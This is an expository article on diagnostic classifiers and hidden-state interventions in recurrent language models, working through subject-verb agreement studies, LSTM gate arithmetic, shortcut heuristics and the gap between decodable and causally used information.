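# Diagnostic classifiers and hidden-state interventions in recurrent language models

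## Verb agreement, LSTM memory and what it means for information to be used

A neural network that processes language keeps its working state as long lists of numbers, and nobody assigns those numbers a meaning in advance. Diagnostic classifiers and hidden-state interventions are two ways to find out what the numbers do. A diagnostic classifier, often called a probe, is a small model that learns to predict a property of a sentence, such as whether its subject is singular or plural, from the network's internal state. In an intervention, a researcher changes that state partway through a sentence and checks whether the output changes. Between 2016 and 2019, linguists and computer scientists applied both methods to the narrow problem of how a language model makes a verb agree with its subject.

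Classifiers were widely used in those years. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the many kinds of information that researchers found in network states, and warns that drawing conclusions from the presence of information still requires care. A network's state can contain information that the network doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about a classifier that reads truthfulness from a newer and much larger language model.

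### Agreement and attractors

An English verb in the present tense changes form with the number of its subject: *the key is*, *the keys are*. Linguists call the requirement number agreement. It looks trivial when subject and verb stand side by side, but other words can come between them:

*The keys to the cabinet are on the table.*

The verb is *are* because the subject is *keys*. *Cabinet* is closer to the verb but does not affect its form. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) turned such sentences into a test for neural networks in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They call a noun like *cabinet* an attractor because it stands between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number from the subject. A noun in between with the same number as the subject is not an attractor. In *soils carried in the floodwaters add nutrients*, for example, *floodwaters*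 calls for the same verb form as *soils*.

That harmless case is why agreement is a good test. A model that follows the rule "agree with the latest noun" gets *the keys are* right. It also gets the soils and floodwaters example right, but only because the latest noun happens to have the same number as the subject. After *the keys to the cabinet*, it produces *is*. The rule fails whenever the last noun before the verb is an attractor, so on those sentences it does worse than random guessing.

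The rule "agree with the first noun" also fails. Linzen and colleagues compare sentence openings that differ by one word. After *the toys of the boy*, the next verb must match *toys*. After *the toys that the boy*, it must match *boy*, because it belongs to the inner clause (*the toys that the boy likes*). Looking back a fixed number of words does not work either, because the material between subject and verb can be any length. The verb's form depends on the structure of the sentence, and a model that reads a string of words has to recover that structure, or something that stands in for it, from the words alone.

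People also make agreement errors. In 1991 the psychologists Bock and Miller had participants listen to the beginning of a sentence, repeat it and complete it. According to *Implicit Prosody and Cue-based Retrieval*, errors were far more likely after *the key to the cabinets* than after *the keys to the cabinet*, the standard example. In a later completion experiment, which Arehalli and Linzen (2024) used as a benchmark in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, people made errors less than 15% of the time even in the condition with the most errors.

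Something very like the latest-noun rule appears in real models partway through training. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) studied small transformers with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs of each size. (A transformer, the design behind most current language models, looks back at earlier words directly instead of carrying a running memory.) At successive points in training, they compared the probabilities the models gave to the right and wrong verb forms. With the verb *be*, the models at first preferred *is*, the more common word, almost regardless of the subject. Then, roughly between training steps 128 and 512, accuracy rose sharply on plural subjects, except where a singular noun followed the subject, and fell sharply on singular subjects followed by a plural noun. Accuracy improved on every type of sentence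 only after that. An average over all the sentences hid most of these changes. Michaelov and Arnett leave open whether the middle phase reflects simple statistics about pairs of neighbouring words or a more general use of recent context, but either would produce a model that appears competent on sentences without an attractor and fails on sentences with one.

### Next-word prediction and the LSTM

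A language model is a network that gives a probability to each possible next word. After *The keys to the cabinet*, it gives some probability to *are*, some to *is*, and a good deal to words that have nothing to do with agreement, such as *in* or *and*. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next in the text. The text has no labels for subjects or grammatical number, so if the network learns to give *are* a higher probability than *is* here, that is because doing so helped it predict text.

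The networks in the 2016–2019 studies are recurrent, meaning they read one word at a time and combine each word with a summary of everything before it. In the oldest and simplest version, the network multiplies the old summary and the new word by two learned tables of weights, adds the results and squashes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. Every word therefore changes the whole summary. Arehalli and Linzen point out that early words, as a result, have little effect by the end of the sequence. This matters for agreement because the subject is often one of those early words.

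The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with a separate memory and a set of valves around it. Each layer carries two vectors from word to word, the cell state c, its longer-term memory, and the hidden state h, its output. At word t it updates them as follows:

```
c_t = f_t * c_(t-1) + i_t * g_t
h_t = o_t * tanh(c_t)
```

The star means that each coordinate gets multiplied separately, so one can follow a single coordinate on its own. A coordinate together with its gates is a unit. The letter g stands for the proposed new content, a number between −1 and 1. The other three letters are the gates, all between 0 and 1:

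- The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory survives. Despite the name, 1 means keep everything and 0 means wipe it.
- The input gate i sets how much of the proposed content gets written into the memory.
- The output gate o sets how much of the memory shows in the hidden state. The function tanh squashes the memory into the range from −1 to 1 first.

At every word, the network uses learned weights to compute the gates and the proposal from the current word and the previous hidden state. A gate can therefore respond to context, for example by opening at a subject and staying shut at a noun inside a phrase. The hidden state then feeds the gates at the next word and the layer above, if there is one. The top layer's hidden state also feeds the output weights that produce the word probabilities. When the output gate is nearly shut, a unit can hold a value in c while almost nothing of it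 appears in h, so it matters which of the two vectors a researcher examines.

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units each and a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

### One unit worked by hand

This example uses the sentence *The key to the cabinets is rusty* and a single unit whose negative values stand for singular and positive values for plural. The choice of sign is arbitrary, though Lakretz and colleagues found a unit in their network that stores a singular subject as a negative value.

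At *key*, the unit writes −0.9 into its memory. Assume that *to* and *the* leave the memory alone. At *cabinets*, the attractor proposes +0.9, and what happens next depends on the gates. With f = 0.98 and i = 0.05:

```
c = 0.98 * (-0.9) + 0.05 * 0.9 = -0.882 + 0.045 = -0.837
```

The memory still says singular, and only a little less firmly than before. In fact it would take seventeen plural nouns in a row to push this unit across zero. With both gates half open, f = i = 0.5, one is enough:

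```
c = 0.5 * (-0.9) + 0.5 * 0.9 = -0.45 + 0.45 = 0
```

The unit no longer holds the subject's number. A second plural noun would take the unit's value to +0.45, and the unit would then hold the attractors' number as if it were the subject's.

Suppose the output gate opens fully just before the verb slot, so that the memory can affect the choice of verb. The protected unit gives h = tanh(−0.837), about −0.684. If its output weights are −2 to *is* and +2 to *are*, it adds 1.37 to the score of *is* and subtracts 1.37 from the score of *are*. Language models turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so a gap of 2.74 makes *is* about 15 times as likely as *are*, if nothing else separates the two words. *Is* then gets about 94% of their combined probability. The unit with the half-open gates contributes nothing to either score, so the two words are equally likely.

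The arithmetic of storage is easy, but controlling the gates is harder. The network has to keep f near 1 and i near 0 from the subject to the verb and stop afterwards, so it needs some trace of where the subject's phrase begins and ends. Lakretz and colleagues similarly say that the network must store the subject's number and keep track of the link between subject and verb. A trained network may spread the number across hundreds of units, since the equations don't require it to use only one.

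### Correct, decodable, used

Someone who says that an LSTM "knows" the subject is singular could mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the model behaves correctly, giving more probability to *is* than to *are* after *the key to the cabinets*. This claim concerns only the output, and whether it holds depends on the scoring method. Linzen and colleagues count a sentence as right whenever the correct form gets the higher probability. Arehalli and Linzen instead treat the two probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, as the rates at which the model would produce each form. If a model gives the correct verb 60% of the pair's probability, it is right by the first method but has a 40% error rate by the second. By the second method, Arehalli and Linzen's LSTMs routinely erred in more than half of the trials with an attractor.

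Another claim is that the number is decodable, meaning that a classifier can predict it from the state better than chance. In Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences, 68% of subjects are singular, so chance is 68%, the score of a classifier that ignores the state and always answers "singular". Decodability is a relation between the state and the property, and it doesn't involve the verb that the model goes on to choose. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces this limitation to the procedure itself, in which researchers train the network first and then train the classifier on a separate task that doesn't involve the network's original one. He writes that early work largely assumed that the network used the information the classifier found.

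The last claim is that the network uses the number. Information in the state is used if changing it changes the network's output. Testing this requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the internal state during processing and then letting the network continue as normal. In the worked example, a researcher could stop the network just before the verb, replace −0.837 with +0.837 and let it finish. The network has read the same words, but *is* drops from 94% of the pair's probability to 6%, so the output depends on this unit's value.

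In an invented network with two units, S and R, the subject's number can be decoded but is not used for the verb. S stores the number of the sentence's first noun and holds it to the end, while R is overwritten at each noun and holds the number of the latest one. The output weights to *is* and *are* come only from R. S feeds no gates, and its output weights run only to *it* and *they*. Training can preserve S because it helps predict pronouns, which may refer back to the subject later in the sentence. After *The keys to the cabinet*, S holds +0.9 (plural) and R holds −0.9 (singular). A classifier that reads S recovers the subject's number perfectly on sentences of this kind, with or without an attractor, but the model still gives *is* a higher probability than *are*. Changing S to −0.9 moves some probability from *they* to *it* and leaves the ratio of *is* to *are* unchanged.

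After *The keys*, with no attractor, the model correctly picks *are* and the classifier correctly decodes "plural" from S, even though S does not drive the verb. Correct behaviour and decoding on such easy sentences are therefore not enough to show that the model uses S for agreement. It does use S for pronouns, so a claim that information is "used" needs to specify what it is used for.

Trained networks do this as well. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count objects. In its final layers, a classifier could read the count from the patches containing objects with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' values with values from another image didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the classifier read the count poorly, but swapping values did change the answer. A weak classifier result therefore doesn't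 prove that the model isn't using that part of the state.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should use classifiers only to suggest hypotheses, then confirm them by other means, such as interventions. That seems right, but the results of interventions also need careful interpretation. Edits to the two-unit network are easy to interpret because its wiring is known. In a trained LSTM, an edit may have no effect simply because the state holds a second copy of the number elsewhere. An edit that does have an effect may have changed more than the number. Barez and colleagues caution that a single change can affect several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the network does not normally use.

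Behavioural tests of LSTMs compare the probabilities of the two verb forms, and diagnostic classifiers predict grammatical number from the hidden state. Neither method changes the state, but other experiments do. A gradient edit moves the state slightly so that a classifier's output is closer to the correct label. An ablation fixes units at zero, and a subspace edit removes or reverses the state's component along chosen directions. Activation patching replaces values in the state with values computed on another sentence.

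## Behavioural tests of whether the model picks the right verb form

Behavioural tests of agreement count how often a network prefers the correct verb form to the wrong one. They don't require access to the network's internal state, so they are easy to run on a million sentences, but the results depend heavily on the sentences chosen. In 2016, one such test led to the conclusion that training on next-word prediction is not enough for an LSTM to learn agreement. Results from better-trained networks reversed that conclusion in 2018, but new test sentences that same year raised doubts about how those networks were succeeding.

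### A million verbs from Wikipedia

Linzen and colleagues took about 1.35 million sentences with a present-tense verb from the English Wikipedia and cut each one off just before the verb. The model had to predict whether the missing verb was singular or plural. The original text supplies the answer, so nobody has to label subjects by hand. They trained on 9% of the items and tested on 90%, so the test set had enough examples of rare constructions.

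Their network was an LSTM with 50 units. It received each of the 10,000 most common words as an arbitrary symbol, without the spelling, so it could not detect the *-s* on *keys* and had to learn from usage that the word is plural. For rarer words, it received part-of-speech tags, which do mark number. After the last word, a small output layer used the LSTM's state to choose singular or plural. Over 20 training runs, the average error rate was 0.83%.

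High overall accuracy on this task is less impressive than it looks, because a network can predict most verb forms from the nouns alone. Linzen and colleagues trained baseline networks that received only the nouns of each sentence, in order. From *The keys to the cabinet*, such a network gets *keys cabinet*, with nothing to show how the two nouns are related. It still made only 4.2% errors, or 4.5% in a version that also received pronouns and names. Most test sentences also lack attractors. *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues, 2018) reports that 94.7% of the 1.21 million test items have none and only 561 have four. A network could therefore fail on every sentence with an attractor and still score about 95%.

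When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the noun-only networks had error rates of 40% or more, while the full network's were 6.5% with singular subjects and 5.4% with plural ones. With four attractors, the noun-only error rate reached 84%, compared with 17.6% for the full network. The full network must have used other words, such as *to*, *of* and *that*, to help identify which noun the verb agrees with.

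The model also relied too much on words like *that*, which introduce relative clauses. With a single attractor, its error rate was 3.2% when there was no relative clause, 9.9% when such a word introduced one, and 25% when the clause had no such word, as in *the landmarks this article lists here are*. In *the ship that the player drives has*, it predicted a plural verb, possibly because *drives* can also be a plural noun.

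All of these networks had trained on explicit number labels, which a language model never gets. Linzen and colleagues therefore compared four training objectives. The number-prediction network had an error rate of 0.83%. A network that also received the upcoming verb, always in its singular form, did slightly better at 0.8%, since knowing that the verb is *eat* helps identify who is eating. A third network learned to judge whether complete sentences were grammatical, after the verb's number had been flipped in half of them. Its error rate was 2.5%, although nothing in its training identified the verb. The language model had an error rate of 6.78%.

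The language model's error rate was eight times that of the number-prediction network, and higher than those of the networks that received only nouns. The comparison with the noun-only networks is a little unfair, because they, like the number-prediction network, were trained on number labels. But the language model also did worse than guessing on the hardest sentences. Jia (2019), in a reading-group post, gives its error rate as 33% with one attractor and 70% with four.

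Fifty units may be too few for a network that has to predict every word, so Linzen and colleagues also tested one of the largest language models of the day, a Google LSTM with two layers of 8,192 units and about a billion parameters. On a sample of 500 sentences with one attractor, its error rate was 28.5%, compared with 32.6% for their 50-unit model. With four attractors, it did worse than a rule that always answers "singular"; Bernardy and Lappin (2017), in *Using Deep Neural Networks to Learn Syntactic Agreement*, put its error rate in that case at about 45%. Linzen and colleagues concluded that LSTMs can learn agreement, but need a more direct training signal in addition to language modelling.

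### Better-trained networks and nonsense sentences

Kuncoro and colleagues repeated the test with a carefully tuned 350-unit LSTM language model. It made 1.3% errors with no attractor, 3.0% with one and 13.8% with four. With four attractors, it did better than the 50-unit network trained on number labels. Kuncoro and colleagues say that LSTMs do learn these dependencies if they have enough capacity. Going from 50 to 150 units improved general word prediction by only about 10% but clearly improved agreement. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Google's far larger model did badly. Its training text may be part of the reason. When Kuncoro and colleagues tested a language model trained on the same corpus, which is mostly news, it made about 20% errors with four attractors.

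In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) raised a further concern about the 2016 test. In *dogs in the neighbourhood often bark*, a model can get the verb right without knowing anything about subjects, because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To remove such help, they used nonce sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless. The title alludes to Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, *colorless green ideas sleep furiously*.

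The researchers started with real sentences from treebanks, which are collections of grammatically annotated text, and chose ones where at least three words separated the two agreeing words. They then replaced every noun, verb, adjective, adverb, name and numeral with a random word of the same grammatical form, and left words like *the*, *for* and *and* in place. For example, *It presents the case for marriage equality and states* became *It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds*. They made nine of these nonce variants from each original sentence. The scoring compared only the singular and plural forms of the target word. Neither form was ever the model's most probable next word in the nonce sentences, which is unsurprising because the correct continuation makes no sense.

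The training data for the language models was 90 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages, and the best models had 650 units per layer. The table gives percent accuracy, first on original sentences and then on nonce sentences. "Frequency" always picks the more common form, "5-gram" predicts from counts of five-word sequences, and "5-word LSTM" is an LSTM limited to a five-word window.

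| Language | Original sentences | Frequency | 5-gram | 5-word LSTM | Full LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41 | 65.9 / 42.5 | 63.4 / 43.4 | 70.2 / 58.2 | 81.0 / 74.1 |
| Italian | 119 | 54.6 / 54.1 | 63.9 / 52.8 | 81.8 / 78.0 | 92.1 / 85.5 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 67.8 / 63.1 | 72.1 / 61.7 | 90.9 / 77.5 | 94.7 / 80.8 |
| Russian | 442 | 60.2 / 54.0 | 73.5 / 56.8 | 91.5 / 85.7 | 96.1 / 88.8 |

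On nonce sentences, the 5-gram model did about as well as raw word frequency, and in English both were below 50%. So counts of short word sequences don't explain the LSTM's score. The LSTM with a short window also scored below the full LSTM in every case, which means the full LSTM used words further back.

The English figures are the weakest part of the evidence. They come from 41 original sentences, so each sentence is worth 2.4 points, and they cover only two constructions. In one, a verb agrees with its subject across an embedded clause. In the other, a verb agrees with an earlier verb, like *presents* and *states* in the example above. Judging from the averages, about 25 of the 41 sentences are subject-verb cases. Accuracy on those fell from 89.6% to 68.7% when random words replaced the original ones. Accuracy on the verb-verb sentences rose from 67.5% to 82.5%, because the originals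 included ambiguous cases such as *if you have any questions or need*, where *need* could be a noun, and the replacement procedure tends to remove such ambiguity. The overall English drop of 7 points therefore averages a drop of 21 points and a rise of 15. Accuracy on the subject-verb construction also fell by 21 points in Hebrew, but by less than one point in Italian.

Gulordava and colleagues also gave the full Italian set to people in an online experiment, with an average of 9.5 judgements per sentence. People chose the right form in 94.5% of the original sentences and 88.4% of the nonce sentences, compared with 92.1% and 85.5% for the LSTM. People's accuracy also fell by about 6 points on the nonce sentences, so the LSTM's similar drop doesn't show that it depends on meaning more than they do. People and the models also found some of the same sentences hard. Given the Italian for *orchard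 of rules truly pedestrian*, both tended to make *pedestrian* agree with *rules*, which is a reasonable reading.

They also ran their English model on the 2016 test. They sampled 2,000 sentences for each of zero, one and two attractors, used all available sentences with three (1,329) and four (347), and removed any that had occurred in the training text. Their model did far better than Google's and came close to the 2016 network with explicit number training. They did not work out which difference between the models was responsible. They tentatively concluded that a network trained only to predict words can build abstract grammatical representations.

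### Shortcuts

Replacing the words in a sentence with random ones keeps a model from relying on familiar word combinations to choose the verb form. It can still rely on word order, because the nouns in the nonce sentence have the same positions and grammatical number as in the original. A model that always makes the verb agree with the first noun will do exactly as well on the nonce version as on the original.

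Matching the verb to the first noun works well on the Wikipedia test. Kuncoro and colleagues found that the subject is the first noun in around 80% of the items with several attractors. After testing sentences where the subject is not the first noun, they concluded that first nouns had confounded the LSTM's results. Lakretz and colleagues treat reliance on the first noun as a serious alternative to the view that the networks had learned syntax.

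Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, found evidence of a different shortcut. They trained LSTMs on number labels, as in the 2016 study, and recruited 384 people to choose between *is* and *are* after the same sentence openings. People made slightly more errors after the prepositional phrase in *the demo tape from the popular rock singers* than after the relative clause in *the demo tape that promoted the rock singers*. The networks instead made many more errors after the relative clause, and their error rate reached 30% in the worst condition.

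Linzen and Leonard suspected that the networks had learned that relative clauses are usually short. They tested this with *the lion that the tigers ate* and longer versions such as *the lion that the extremely hungry tigers ate*. Just before *ate*, the network should predict a plural verb to match *tigers*. After *ate*, the relative clause is over, so the next verb should be singular to match *lion*. As the clause got longer, errors after *ate* went down and errors before it went up, even though *tigers* always came right before *ate*. The networks apparently became more likely to treat the clause as finished. Neither "agree with the first noun" nor "agree with the latest noun" would produce this pattern, since neither rule depends on clause length.

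In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) generated about 350,000 pairs of sentences from templates instead of taking sentences from existing text. The pairs cover agreement and two other grammatical phenomena, and the two sentences in each agreement pair differ only in the form of one verb. They trained an LSTM using Gulordava and colleagues' recipe and the same 90 million words. They counted the model as correct when it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, and they also had people judge the same pairs.

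The templates use every combination of singular and plural nouns, so we can also calculate what the two simple rules would score. The last two columns of the table give those scores. The verb being tested is in capitals.

| Sentence type | LSTM | People | First-noun rule | Latest-noun rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The author LAUGHS* | 94% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| *The bankers knew the officer SMILES* | 99% | 93% | 50% | 100% |
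| *The farmer near the parents SMILES* | 57% | 85% | 100% | 50% |
| *The officers that love the skater SMILE* | 56% | 88% | 100% | 50% |
| *The farmer that the parents love SWIMS* | 50% | 85% | 100% | 50% |
| *The farmer that the parents LOVE swims* | 84% | 78% | 50% | 100% |

Marvin and Linzen cite the LSTM's 99% accuracy as evidence that it doesn't assume the first noun is the subject, and this is the best reply to the first-noun objection. But the LSTM did well where the latest noun gives the right answer and was close to chance where it doesn't, which suggests it follows a cruder rule of matching the verb to the latest noun.

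The LSTM didn't simply follow the latest noun either. In sentences like *the farmer that the parents love swims*, that rule would be right only when the two nouns match in number. The LSTM's accuracy was 83% with two singular nouns but only 50% with two plural ones, which suggests a general preference for singular verbs. It was 51% with a singular subject and a plural attractor, and 18% with a plural subject and a singular attractor, where following the latest noun and preferring singular verbs both lead to the wrong verb. The LSTM seems more likely to have combined weak cues than to have followed one rule, since no single rule fits all four results.

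Oddly, models trained the same way scored 81% on Gulordava and colleagues' English sentences but 57% on sentences as simple as *the farmer near the parents smiles*. Marvin and Linzen, who wrote the simpler sentences, think theirs are probably harder syntactically. That can't be the whole reason, since Kuncoro and colleagues' LSTM was wrong on only 3% of Wikipedia sentences with one attractor. The choice of verb probably matters too. Even when the subject was the only noun in the sentence, Marvin and Linzen's LSTM was right 100% of the time with *is* and *are* but only 60% with *swims*.

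Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, distinguish whether a model would inflect any verb correctly in a given sentence from whether it correctly inflects the verbs it is likely to produce there. They found that the usual tests overestimate the model's ability with arbitrary verbs, and that models score up to 40% better on verbs to which they assign high probability in context. A test built from real text uses the verb that the writer chose, which will often be a likely one, whereas templates reuse verbs such as *swims* regardless of context.

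The tests also differ in scoring, as Marvin and Linzen compared whole sentences while the 2016 and 2018 corpus tests compared single words. Marvin and Linzen note that even in the relative-clause sentences, their LSTM typically gave the grammatical word a higher probability than the ungrammatical one at the point where the two sentences differ. Some of its failures may therefore result from scoring the whole sentence.

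Gulordava and colleagues argued that memorised sequences can't explain the scores, because their constructions are rare and the words between the two agreeing words vary. Even in Hebrew, where the constructions are most common, they average 0.8% of sentences. This is a good argument against memorisation, but it doesn't rule out a simple rule such as making the verb agree with the first noun.

### Changing what the network learns from

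If models learn shortcuts from easy sentences, training on harder ones should discourage this. In 2016, Linzen and colleagues found that training only on sentences with at least one noun between subject and verb cut the error rate with one attractor from 4.1% to 3.0%. *Can RNNs trained on harder subject-verb agreement instances still perform well* (2020) describes a similar gain across prepositional phrases and relative clauses, but the models got worse on simple sentences with no noun in between.

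Lepori, Linzen and McCoy (2020), in *Representations of Syntax [MASK] Useful*, found the same trade-off in an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions and predicts whether a hidden verb is singular or plural. Brief extra training on just 500 constructed sentences greatly improved its accuracy on sentences with several attractors but reduced it on sentences without any. They suspect that the extra training discouraged shortcuts that work on easy sentences. A network that had learned the real rule would be unlikely to get worse at *the keys are*, although extra training on a narrow set of sentences can also disrupt what a network already does well.

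Another approach is to build phrase structure into the model. Kuncoro and colleagues tested recurrent neural network grammars, which assemble words into phrases as they process a sentence. The best version had an error rate of 8.9% on sentences with four attractors, compared with 14.1% for a plain LSTM. An LSTM trained on the same phrase annotations, written out as a sequence, did no better than the plain one. However, the plain LSTM was the best of the three at predicting text. Gulordava and colleagues had found that, among their models, those that predicted words better were also better at agreement. That link seems to hold among LSTMs of one kind but not across different designs.

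Languages differ in how often other nouns come between a subject and its verb. *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen, 2019) isolated this factor by training LSTMs with number labels on versions of English that differ only in word order. In the usual subject-verb-object order, 13% of sentences had an attractor among the verb's own subject and object, and accuracy on the subject's number was 95.4%. When the object came before the verb, as in *the man the apples eats*, the share of attractors rose to 78% and accuracy fell to 90.6%. Ravfogel and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards recent nouns. The result is also a reason for caution in comparing languages by their raw scores, such as the poor results that an earlier study got for Basque.

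In *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, Mitchell and Bowers (2020) trained recurrent networks on sentence structures that no natural language uses and that people struggle to process. The networks still learned number agreement, so good scores on English don't show that a network learns agreement the way people do.

### Gender in French

A sentence often marks number in several places. A French noun's gender is a fixed property of the word, and the plural article doesn't show it: *la robe* (the dress, feminine) and *le sac* (the bag, masculine) become *les robes* and *les sacs*. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2022), in *Do LSTMs See Gender?*, used this to test whether an LSTM gets gender from the noun itself or from the article. They trained a two-layer, 650-unit language model on French text and compared the probabilities of masculine and feminine forms, such as *bleu* and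 *bleue* after *la robe est*.

With no attractor, the LSTM was right at least 98% of the time in both the singular and the plural, and up to 11 gender-neutral words between the noun and the word agreeing with it did not lower its accuracy. When Sukumaran and colleagues added a noun of the same number but the other gender, as in *la robe avec le sac est bleue*, accuracy was 91% in the singular and 86% in the plural on adjectives, and 97% and 92% on passive verbs. They suggest that the LSTM relies partly on the article, which would explain why it does worse in the plural, where *les* does not show gender.

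In *les robes avec le sac sont bleues*, the only article that shows gender belongs to the wrong noun. A model that followed articles should do badly on such sentences, but the LSTM's accuracy was above 95%. Perhaps the plural verb *sont* helps, since only one of the two nouns can be its subject. If so, the LSTM was combining number and gender to find the right noun, which a simple article rule would not do.

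### Transformers

LSTMs are no longer the standard design for language models, and the scores from 2016 to 2018 come from small networks. By early 2019 a transformer had done much better on sentences with attractors. Jia cites a test in which BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, had an error rate of 3–4%, with no increase from one attractor to four. BERT also reads the words after the verb, so its error rate isn't directly comparable with the LSTM results.

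Michaelov and Arnett, whose small transformers went through a phase of making the verb agree with the nearest noun, also measured learning curves for verbs other than *be*. The models first favoured the plural form of these verbs, such as *admire*, because it is more frequent in the training text, whereas with *be* they first favoured the singular. Accuracy then dropped on plural subjects followed by a singular noun, and finally rose on every type of sentence. The early errors therefore reflected which form was more common, not a fixed preference for singular or plural.

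The way transformers split words into pieces also affects the scores. For some verbs, the singular form is two pieces and the plural is one, so the model has to predict both pieces to produce the singular. The same phases appeared with these verbs, but generally later in training. Larger models improved faster and more completely than smaller ones.

Michaelov and Arnett also point out that a model that only counts five-word sequences scores well above chance on parts of BLiMP, a widely used set of sentence pairs for testing grammar. A model can therefore do well on those parts without learning a general grammatical rule, much as a model could score 95% on the Wikipedia test using only the nouns.

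### One wrong verb, two explanations

Marvin and Linzen's LSTM did worst on sentences like *the authors that the minister likes laugh*, where it was right 18% of the time. *Minister* may have overwritten the plural number of *authors* in the hidden state before the model reached the verb. Or the state may still have held the plural, but a stronger signal from *minister* outweighed it at the output. These two failures can produce the same probabilities for *laugh* and *laughs*.

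A correct answer doesn't show which rule the network used. After *the keys to the cabinet*, a network that stores the grammatical number of the subject and one that stores the number of the first noun will both favour *are*. Further test sentences, such as *the bankers knew the officer smiles*, can separate these two rules, but this only works for rules that somebody has thought to test. Even if a network scored perfectly on all of these tests, someone would have to examine its hidden state to learn which part holds the number and how long it stays there.

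## How diagnostic classifiers read a hidden state, and the controls they need

An LSTM may spread the grammatical number of a sentence's subject over hundreds of coordinates of its hidden state. A diagnostic classifier is trained to predict grammatical number from a weighted combination of those coordinates. Training the classifier is easy, but interpreting its score is harder because it can learn things from its training examples that the network never learned.

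### The procedure

To test whether a state contains the subject's number, a researcher would:

1. Run the trained language model on a set of sentences, keeping its weights fixed.
2. Save the hidden state h at a chosen word, such as the last word before the verb.
3. Label each saved state singular or plural according to the subject of the sentence, whichever verb form the model prefers.
4. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the labels from the states.
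5. Measure its accuracy on states from new sentences.

The classifier has one weight for each coordinate of the state, which together form the vector w, and a constant b:

```
p(plural) = sigmoid(w . h + b)
```

The dot means multiplying each weight by its coordinate and adding up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^-x), turns any number into a probability. Suppose the state has only two coordinates, and training has produced w = (2, -1) and b = 0. For the state h = (0.6, 0.2):

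```
w . h + b = 2 * 0.6 - 1 * 0.2 + 0 = 1.0
p(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^-1) = 0.73
```

The answer is plural, because p is above 0.5. For h = (0.1, 0.6), the sum is −0.4 and p is 0.40, so the answer is singular. The answer is plural when twice the first coordinate exceeds the second. The sign of a single coordinate can't distinguish these two states, because all four coordinates are positive.

Training penalises the classifier for giving the correct label a low probability. In bits, the penalty is −log2 of that probability. If the subject in the first case is plural, the correct label got 0.73 and the penalty is 0.45 bits. If it is singular, the correct label got 0.27 and the penalty is 1.89 bits. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the total penalty.

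Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such classifiers to thermometers, since they take a measurement at each layer without affecting the network. In a 50-layer network that classifies images, the classifiers' error rate fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the last layer tested. It fell because a weighted sum could extract information about the image more easily from later layers, even though no layer can contain more of that information than the image itself. Ease of extraction is worth measuring in a language model too, because the model's own output layer computes weighted sums of the hidden state.

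### Two ways to do arithmetic

Researchers at the University of Amsterdam introduced the term "diagnostic classifier" in a 2016 workshop paper. The extended version, *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017), describes recurrent networks trained to evaluate expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), reading one symbol at a time. It analyses the best of 20 networks with 15 gated recurrent units (GRUs) each. GRUs are related to LSTMs and have gates but no separate cell state.

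They considered two strategies for working out an expression from left to right. One keeps a running total, adding or subtracting each number as soon as it arrives. It has to keep track of the operators, because a minus sign in front of a bracket reverses the signs inside. The other works out each bracket separately, so it also needs a stack on which to store the unfinished results of the surrounding brackets. The two strategies call for different values in memory partway through:

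| Last symbol read | Running total | Stack-based strategy, current result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | −1 |
| 7 | −1 | 6 |
| final bracket | −1 | −1 |

Hupkes and colleagues trained one linear model to predict the running total from the GRU's state at every step, and another to predict the stack-based results. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions correlated with the true running total at r = 0.95 and with the true stack-based results at r = 0.52. The running total and the stack-based result are equal at some steps, as in the first and last rows of the table, so the 0.52 correlation doesn't mean that the network partly used a stack. Another classifier predicted whether the network should currently be adding or subtracting. It was 98–100% accurate on expressions with up to five numbers and 93% accurate on those with nine.

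The running-total account did not fit all the results. The classifier did poorly on right-branching expressions such as (5 − (2 − (3 + 7))), in which all the brackets close at the end. These should be easy for a running total because no number follows a closing bracket, so there is never an earlier sign to restore. The GRU's own answers were also much worse on such expressions, and the decoded totals changed smoothly where the true totals jump. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly follows the running-total strategy. However, they compared only two strategies, and a third with similar intermediate values could fit just as well.

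### Why not look at single units?

Hupkes and colleagues first plotted the activity of all 15 units. Units 1 and 12 both changed sharply when the calculation switched from adding to subtracting. But unit 12 had almost no weight in the output layer, so its activity had little direct effect on the answer.

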